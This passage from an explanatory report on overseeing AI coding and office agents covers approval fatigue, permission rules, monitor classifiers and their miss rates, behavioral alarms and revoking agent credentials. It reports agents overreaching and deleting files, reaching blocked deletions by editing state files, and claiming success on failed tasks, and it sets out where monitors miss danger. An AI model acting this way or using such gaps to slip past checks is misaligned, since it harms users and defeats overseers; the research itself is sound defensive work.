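Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic concedes that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many people are clicking by reflex. The second claim doesn't follow from the rate alone. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the person refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. Then:

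approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. Raising *c* from the testers' 13.6% to 100% would lower the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an observer could not tell a vigilant user from an inattentive one from that rate alone. Nearly all the refusals would be of harmless requests, perhaps because the user preferred a different approach.

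The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't measure fatigue either, since plans give people more to object to. The rise from the 93% approval rate Anthropic reported in the earlier post doesn't measure it, because people may have become less careful, but the agent may also have started making better requests.

The 97% also leaves out every permission prompt that users have turned off, so it misses some of the people most tired of prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, many broad enough to let almost any code run.

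Following the same people over time gives a better picture. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They were reviewing finished code rather than answering permission prompts, but they faced a similar stream of decisions.

The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Although 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

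Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, because people who trusted the agents more for good reasons would still have inspected the code just as closely. But comments mostly record problems that a reviewer found, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

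Planting known errors avoids the problem, because the experimenter knows which approvals are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this as a routine check on people who oversee agents. A company could occasionally send its clerk a fake invoice with an altered account number, set up so that no money moves, and record whether the clerk refuses it. The company would learn more from the result than from a year of approval rates. The test would also take some of the clerk's time and perhaps reduce goodwill.

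### Developers' accounts of their own habits

Interviews and surveys help explain why people stop reading permission requests, though they can't measure how many dangerous ones people miss. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

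Other interviewees described pressure more than tiredness. One often approved requests because they were rushing to deliver something. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. These people might read the first request of the day no more carefully than the last, in which case rest would not help.

In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, much of the fast clicking is reasonable. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so people may overestimate how well they switch from skimming to reading.

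*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. General carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain inattention to permission prompts. A developer may take much more care over code that colleagues will read than over a command whose effects never appear in that code.

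Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and people who give agents more freedom may hear about more incidents. But the result is little evidence that warning people about the dangers will make them read prompts.

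Public reports show what can happen after people stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, most from public bug trackers. It classifies 158 as confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

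One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is consistent with the interviews, but the reports are not evidence of how common it is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

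### Letting people set rules in advance

If too many requests wear people down, one remedy is to send fewer. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the load increases. In the simulation, extra requests help up to a point and then do harm, forming an inverted U. Turan notes that the curve still needs to be fitted to real reviewers.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this remedy could help. Suppose an agent makes sixty requests and only ten of them matter. If the harness shows the clerk only those ten, the clerk might catch dangerous ones at the early rate of 17% instead of slipping towards 5%. That would be roughly a threefold improvement, but the clerk would still miss about five out of six. The remedy could do better only if seeing fewer requests made people more attentive than the testers were at the start.

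One way to reduce the number of confirmation requests is to set standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a whole class of actions. Ting Yan tested such rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

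One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a reviewing model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

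| Design | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when people were asked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Reviewing model first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The rules cut requests by about 40% but weakened protection. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the group with the reviewing model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Setting the rules took time, so the time saved compared with asking every time was small enough to be due to chance.

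The main reason is that most of the rules postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. Under the "ask" rules, 199 attempts at overreach went to the rule's author for approval, and people approved 133. Only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led to a request for an overreaching action that the same person had earlier said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of these requests.

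Choosing "ask" for spending was understandable, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted along with the lounge pass that they didn't. That reason didn't apply to private information, which none of the assigned tasks required, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for it. They had no way of knowing in advance what the tasks would require, and keeping the decision open must have seemed cautious.

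It is less clear why people with rules then approved more of what they saw. Selection could explain part of this, since the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and so received no request about it. It can't explain the whole result, though, because the figure for overreach blocked already includes everything that "never" rules stopped. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this, and people reported high control under all three designs.

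Fatigue is a poor explanation, because the group with rules saw fewer requests than the group that decided every time, yet refused a smaller share of the overreaching ones. Participants spent only about two minutes deciding, which is too short to show what rules might do for someone who faces hundreds of requests a week. No real money or messages were at stake either. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants recruited earlier.

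### Permissions with a limited scope

Broad categories force a choice between "never" and "ask" because each one mixes good actions with bad. A narrower rule might be easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers such rules when the agent makes a request. Suppose an agent wants to search the folder of timber invoices. A conventional "always allow" would approve the search tool everywhere, including in the payroll folder. ConLeash offers to allow searches only in the invoice folder, and asks again if the agent looks elsewhere.

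To do this, it describes each tool call by four properties:

*φ* = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, *τ*, *E*⟩

Here *l*ᵢ is where the input comes from, *l*ₒ is where the output goes, *τ* is how sensitive the data is, and *E* is what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A new call *φ* runs without a prompt only if it falls within some approved boundary *φ′* on all four properties, written *φ* ⊑ *φ′*. Permission to read the invoice folder therefore doesn't cover deleting its contents or emailing them to someone outside the company. A language model works out the properties and can get them wrong, but conventional code compares them with the boundary.

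Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, who also used a conventional prompt with the options "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Permissions they had already given let 41.9% of tool calls run without another request. People were evidently willing to grant permissions in advance when doing so didn't commit them to too much.

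The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had previously authorized. A lasting permission for a whole tool would have stopped none of these, whereas ConLeash detected 278. Li and colleagues used their own definition of a boundary to identify the 291 calls, which favors their system, but it is still fair to criticize "always allow" for stopping none of them.

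Detecting that the agent has stepped outside a permission normally just produces another request. The 278 detections come to between five and six per session, and each one depends on the person reading the request. The behavioral results from the 16 people show which permissions they granted, but not how often they refused when the agent stepped outside one. Yan's experiment gives reason to worry about those decisions, since participants approved two thirds of the overreach that their own rules sent back to them.

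ConLeash also accepts absolute prohibitions, which block an action without a prompt and override any permission the user has given. The 16 people wrote 48 of these in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone else, and the system enforced 45. The other three were too vague to turn into rules, such as "don't touch my photos".

If the invoice agent's restriction to accounts on file were a prohibition of this kind, the harness would block the timber payment no matter how many requests the clerk had answered that day. If the supplier really had changed banks, it would have to wait for its money until someone phoned to check and updated the record.

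## Deciding when to interrupt an agent

Because of confirmation fatigue, the harness has to be selective about when it interrupts. It can weigh the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake, space out its checks over a long task, or wait for a sign of danger.

### Act, ask or do nothing

The usual way to weigh these drawbacks comes from work on LookOut, a Microsoft email assistant that read incoming messages and opened the user's calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. Because LookOut sometimes guessed wrong, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for when such a program should act, ask or do nothing.

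LookOut estimated from the text of the message the probability *p* that the user wanted the action. The designer gave a value *u* to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts (*A*) or doesn't (¬*A*), and whether the user wants the action (*G*) or doesn't (¬*G*). The expected values are:

acting: *p* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

not acting: *p* · *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

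These are equal at a threshold *p*\*, above which the program should act:

*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *b*)

Here *h* = *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) is the harm from an unwanted action, and *b* = *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*) is the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure that the action is wanted.

Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action, but worse than taking a wanted action without asking, because it takes the user's time. If the program can ask, it has two thresholds instead of one. It does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the upper one, and asks in between.

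Suppose that paying the timber invoice loses £4,200 if it is fraudulent, leaving it unpaid costs £50 in fees and goodwill if it is genuine, and asking the clerk costs £2 in staff time. If the clerk always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever the probability that the invoice is genuine is between 4% and 99.95%, which covers almost every case of real doubt.

The result changes if the clerk is inattentive. Suppose the clerk approves every genuine payment but refuses only 13.6% of fraudulent ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Asking is then the best option only when the chance that the invoice is genuine is between 98.7% and 99.65%. Below that range, the company does better to leave the invoice unpaid, because asking a clerk who approves nearly everything is almost the same as paying. A designer using Horvitz's rule can account for this by assigning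 a lower value to asking about an unwanted action, but has to know how often people answer wrongly.

Horvitz also let the values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold falls for someone in a hurry, who loses more from inaction. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. An invoice agent could similarly draft the payment and leave the clerk to send it.

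LookOut's task was simpler than a present-day agent's. It had to estimate the probability of one kind of request, and a wrong guess meant an extra click for the user. An agent can take thousands of different actions, some of them very harmful, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for most of them.

### Scheduling checks in a long task

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, but in a long task, an early mistake can spoil all the work built on it. The value of a check therefore also depends on how much work the agent has done since the last one. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models the timing of checks as a scheduling problem.

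In an initial study, eight people supervised real agents on five tasks each. They usually went through the same four stages: checking whether the result looked right, reading the steps from the beginning to find where it had gone wrong, correcting the mistake, and waiting while the agent redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

The model finds the schedule that takes the least time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

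*T*[*i*, *j*] = *c*ⱼ + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σₘ *q*ₘ · (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and the terms are:

- *c*ⱼ is the time the person takes to confirm the result at step *j*.
- *P* is the probability that all the steps since *i* are correct.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the task from step *j*, using the best schedule from there on.
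- *q*ₘ is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*.
- *D*ₘ is the time to diagnose it, which means inspecting every step from *i* + 1 to *m*.
- *F*ₘ is the time to tell the agent how to correct it.
- *R*ₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step, because the redone work also needs checking and may also be wrong.

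The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time, *F*ₘ. The person has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found, so correction time doesn't affect where the checks should go.

A task with two steps is short enough to work by hand. Let each step succeed with probability *p*, and let every confirmation, diagnosis and redo cost one unit. If the person checks after each step, the cost *x* of getting one step right is one unit for the check plus, if the step is wrong, one to diagnose it, one to redo it and the cost of checking again:

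*x* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(2 + *x*), so *x* = (3 − 2*p*)/*p*

Two steps cost 2*x*. If the person checks only at the end, the cost *y* is:

*y* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(3 + *y*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(3 + *x*), so *y* = (1 + (1 − *p*)(6 + *p*))/*p*

The second term covers a mistake at step one, which takes one unit to diagnose and two to redo both steps. The third covers a mistake at step two, which takes two units to diagnose and one to redo that step.

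| Success per step | Check only at the end | Check each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.62 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

An extra check on a reliable agent usually finds nothing, so waiting saves effort. Checking early is worthwhile when the agent is unreliable, because the check can catch the first mistake before the agent builds on it.

For longer tasks, checking every few steps works better than checking every step or only at the end. With twelve steps and a success rate of 0.9 per step, the same formula gives about 17.2 units for checking only at the end, 16 for checking every step, and 10.5 for checking every third step.

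Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the time saved came from tasks where the agent made a mistake early, which took about 29% less time. Intermediate checks made tasks 4.5% slower when the mistake came late.

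The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because each comparison used a pair of runs with a planted mistake. By the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and in those the extra checks only take time. The experiment also had no group that checked at regular intervals, so it supports checking partway through but doesn't show that the calculated schedule works better than a simple one.

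### Harm that redoing cannot repair

The model minimizes time, so the worst a mistake can do is make the agent repeat some work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a mistake that repeating work can't fix. A user asked Claude Code to clean up a folder that contained scratch files, project notes and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The paper reports that the agent deleted every file, including the passwords.

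Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest adding money and risk to the cost of redoing work, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. The second suggestion matters more because, in their model, the person checks steps that the agent has already carried out. Even a huge redo cost would only limit how much the agent builds on a mistake, not prevent the mistake. For a deletion or a bank transfer, the harness has to hold the action before it runs, and something other than a schedule has to trigger the hold.

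The model also assumes that people always judge correctly when they check, but participants in the first study missed a mistake in five of the 40 trials.

### Fixed rules and graded responses

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as asking about any payment to an account that isn't on file. Anyone can read the rule, and it produces the same result every time. But it covers only the dangers somebody foresaw, and someone still has to decide what should happen when an action breaks it.

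Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, present a monitor that chooses among four responses. The agent submits a plan that lists each step's tool, arguments, permissions and cost, and whether the step is reversible. Conventional code checks the plan against nine rules, which cover matters such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and operations driven by untrusted input. It also searches the arguments for passwords and other sensitive data. Each breach has a severity from low to critical. Separately, a small statistical model estimates a risk score *ρ* between 0 and 1 from features such as the plan's length and whether it deletes anything. NEXUS then applies the first line that fits:

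1. If there are two or more critical breaches, block the plan.
2. If there is one critical breach, block the plan when *ρ* is at least 0.75, and otherwise ask the user to confirm it.
3. If there is a high-severity breach, ask the user to confirm.
4. If there is a medium-severity breach, send the plan back to the agent for revision.
5. If *ρ* is at least 0.70, ask the user to confirm.
6. Otherwise, allow the plan.

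Revision is a useful addition to Horvitz's options because it takes none of the user's time. If the agent plans to delete everything in a folder that matches a pattern, NEXUS can make it name the files first. The NEXUS cost formula gives a revision a third of the weight of a confirmation and a tenth of the weight of a block.

On 128 test plans, NEXUS chose the right response 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the rules alone. The two were equally good at separating safe plans from unsafe ones, so the risk score helped only with choosing the response. The 64% is not very high, given that the test plans came from the same nine templates as the training plans.

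NEXUS also can't detect a danger that doesn't show in the plan. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, it did no better than the rules alone. The timber invoice poses the same problem, because paying a fraudster and paying a supplier who has changed banks involve the same tool, amount and new account. NEXUS could at best send both payments to the clerk.

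### Claude Code's auto mode

A reviewing model can take into account what the user asked for, which fixed rules mostly can't. The most widely documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits later in the project's history. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The user's own permission rules apply first, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

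The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. However, the classifier then can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The classifier did worse on cases of overreach when Anthropic included the removed text. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

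The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. Both treat whatever the user asked for as authorized and whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches from a shared server.

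When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the process.

This fallback responds to a pattern of behavior, which a review of a single action can't do. Three consecutive blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier keeps misjudging a legitimate task, and a person can tell which. The total of twenty is a weaker signal in a very long session. Anthropic measured false blocks at 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Neither limit helps with dangerous actions that the classifier allows, because both count only blocks.

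The classifier blocks some actions even when the user has permitted them. To send secrets to an outside service, for example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found that serious unrequested harm was less than half as common in auto mode as with manual approval. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, about the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap also held at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

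But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Auto mode's percentage falls if Anthropic's safety systems flag sessions in which the agent attempted something dangerous and the classifier blocked it, because those harmless sessions add to the flagged total. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions of each kind, so the comparison can't show how much harm auto mode prevents overall.

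### Why measured miss rates differ

Anthropic first measured the classifier's miss rate at 17%, using 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting a project's history.

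*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on cases like this. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about managing software systems. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which target the user means, how far the action may reach or how risky it is. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for deleting something was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

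Another weakness is that a command's text may not reveal what the command does. The scratch-notes experiment in *Approval Laundering* relied on this weakness, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Shall We Approve?* They ran auto mode on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks that each contain a possible harm, and on YoloFS-Ext, a set of 102 tasks in which the harm is inside a tool the user asks the agent to run.

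| Test of auto mode | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | Dangerous commands allowed | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | Dangerous actions allowed | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 81.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, SABER | Tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% |
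| Wu and colleagues, YoloFS-Ext | Tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% |

The difficulty of the cases probably explains most of the spread. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, whereas AmPermBench consists entirely of ambiguous requests. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different workload. But ambiguous requests also occur in ordinary work, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that several kinds of agents overstep when given them. A company whose staff write vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic's 17%.

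The SABER result looks good only because it measures how often the agent caused harm, rather than how much harm auto mode prevented. With no approval at all, the same agent model caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks, so auto mode's 14.8% is a reduction of about a quarter. On YoloFS-Ext, the rate without approval was 71.6%, and auto mode barely reduced it. Wu and colleagues also ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than the version that Anthropic's customers use. That version has also changed since the AmPermBench test in April, and the classifier now receives more information about a project before it decides whether to allow destructive commands.

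In tests with deliberate attacks, the classifier missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to send data out and 7% of a test set from the safety company Apollo Research. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode through planted instructions succeeded.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

A stricter reviewer doesn't help much when the danger is in what a command does and doesn't show in its text. Wu and colleagues made a harmless twin of each YoloFS-Ext task, with the same request and command but a safe tool. A reviewing model that read the whole conversation let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins because it had no way to tell them apart from the dangerous tasks.

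Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project with no network access. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of which files changed, which passwords the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewing model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. The median review took about three seconds, roughly the same as without the report.

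This is strong evidence for trying out a command before deciding whether to allow it, at least for commands that work on local files. A tool that behaves differently when it detects a test could still get past Caper, though this wasn't tested. A harness also can't try out a bank transfer this way, because it can't make a copy of the bank's systems.

### Alarms based on behavior

An agent can also go wrong without any single dangerous action, for instance by repeating the same steps for an hour. It could report this itself, but Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that it rarely does. Their agent failed 71 of 361 tasks on a simulated desktop computer and claimed success in 64 of those 71.

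Their monitor therefore watches the agent's behavior from outside. At each step it combines six signals into a score *S*ₜ. The signals include how much the agent writes, how often it uses phrases such as "different approach", and how far the next screen departs from what usually follows in a successful run. The monitor keeps a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

A suspicious step raises the total, and an ordinary step lowers it, though never below zero. One suspicious step therefore has little effect, but a long run of them pushes the total past a threshold and sets off the alarm.

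The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 10% of successful runs, and a statistical test picks a threshold that stays within that limit with 95% confidence. The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful because a company that has just started using an agent may have very few.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarms | Failures detected | Median warning before the end |
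|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of failures detected, and it no longer holds when the agent changes. After the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, so they recommend setting the threshold again after every such change.

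The alarm works best when the agent visibly struggles. At the 10% limit, it detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, but none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually failed quickly and then reported success. It would probably detect an invoice agent stuck on the bank's login page, but an agent that promptly paid the fraudster and moved on to the next invoice would appear to be working normally.

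An alarm of this kind is therefore a better reason to look at the task than to stop it. Halting every run that set off an alarm cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of those runs would have succeeded. Bringing in a stronger model to correct the agent after an alarm rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks and used that model on only 38 of them. Rerunning all 70 from the start with the stronger model doing the planning also rescued 23.

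### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate reviewer mostly raises false alarms when danger is rare. Let *π* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. Then:

share of alarms that are correct = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. Anthropic's figures for the two stages of its classifier give roughly these results:

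| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action, but five out of six remaining alarms are still false. With the same classifier, about two thirds of the alarms would be correct if one action in a hundred were dangerous instead of one in a thousand. The calculation is approximate because Anthropic measured misses and false alarms on different sets of actions.

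In auto mode, the agent usually has to make just one more attempt after a false alarm. If the harness sent every alarm to a person, that person would probably develop the alert fatigue seen in doctors.

An alarm can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. Suppose an alarm on a payment the size of the timber invoice has a 17% chance of being correct, and the costs are the same as before. Paying anyway would lose £714 on average, while asking an attentive clerk would cost £2. But if the clerk refuses only 13.6% of fraudulent payments, asking would cost about £619 on average, so the harness should block the payment without asking, which would cost about £41.

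## Removing an agent's authority

Blocking the timber payment leaves the agent with its bank credential. If the company no longer trusts the agent with money, it has to revoke the agent's authority.

### The test for revocation

Removing an agent's authority means the agent can't act even if the model decides to. Cancelling the agent's bank credential removes its authority to make payments. Typing "stop all payments" into the chat doesn't, because the model may still propose a payment and nothing would stop it.

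The model weighs an instruction to stop against the original request to finish the job. The instruction also has no effect until the harness next runs the model, which might be after a long tool call. Instructions are still worth giving, because they are quick and usually work. But they rely on the model's judgement, and people often want to stop an agent because they have begun to doubt that judgement.

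The company has to apply the test separately to each action it is worried about, because the results can differ. An agent without a payment credential, for example, may still be able to read the mailbox and send email, which may be what the company wants.

### Five ways to remove authority

A company can refuse a class of actions, switch the agent to read-only access, withdraw its credentials or let them expire, end its process, or isolate the machine it runs on. These are listed roughly from least to most severe, and any of them can leave something running. The table gives the usual outcomes, though services differ.

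| Method | Actions under way | Queued jobs | Copied credentials | Agents it started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a class of actions | Finish | Run, unless they pass through the same check | Still work outside the check | Continue, unless they pass through the same check |
| Read-only access | Usually finish | Cannot write, if they use the same account | Cannot write, if they belong to the same account | Keep any write access of their own |
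| Withdraw credentials | Finish if the service has accepted them | Fail if they need the credential when they run | Fail if they are copies of the withdrawn one | Keep any credentials of their own |
| End the process | May finish at the outside service | Run if another system holds the queue | Still work | May continue |
| Isolate the machine | May finish at the outside service | Run if another system holds the queue | Still work on other machines | Continue on other machines |

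A more severe method doesn't always cover more. If the agent has copied its payment credential to a second machine, isolating the first machine leaves the second copy usable, but cancelling the credential disables both copies.

The harness can refuse a class of actions, such as every call to the payment tool. The clerk can switch this refusal on or off in a second, but it covers only the calls that the harness checks. Agents may find a way around it, such as the file edits in Ji and colleagues' tests.

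Read-only access lets the agent keep matching invoices to purchase records while the bank refuses any payment it attempts. It protects the records from changes but doesn't keep them confidential, since an agent that can read the payroll and send email can still leak it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that coding agents commonly keep access for a whole task when they need it for only one part. Credentials that expire prevent this. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access for one part and removes it when a trusted check shows that the part is finished. In tests, PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to use the old access, while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but never removed them allowed all ten. The two systems completed the tasks equally well. Ten attempts is a small number, but ordinary code enforces the rule, so the result should vary much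 less than a model's judgement would.

Withdrawing a credential also cuts off anyone else who uses it. Replit (2026) lets customers replace the credentials of a live database, but doing so redeploys the customer's live app, and the customer has to update any outside tools that use the old connection. People will hesitate to do that for what may be a false alarm. If the agent has its own credential, the company can cancel it without disturbing anything else.

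Ending an agent's process stops the model from proposing anything but leaves the agent's permissions in place. Cloudflare's agent platform, for example, has a command that forcibly stops an agent started by another agent. The stopped agent keeps its stored data and restarts the next time it is called. Stopping an agent this way fails the test for revocation, because the restarted agent can do everything it could do before.

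Isolating the machine an agent runs on cuts its network connections, which is useful when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors agents from outside that machine. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

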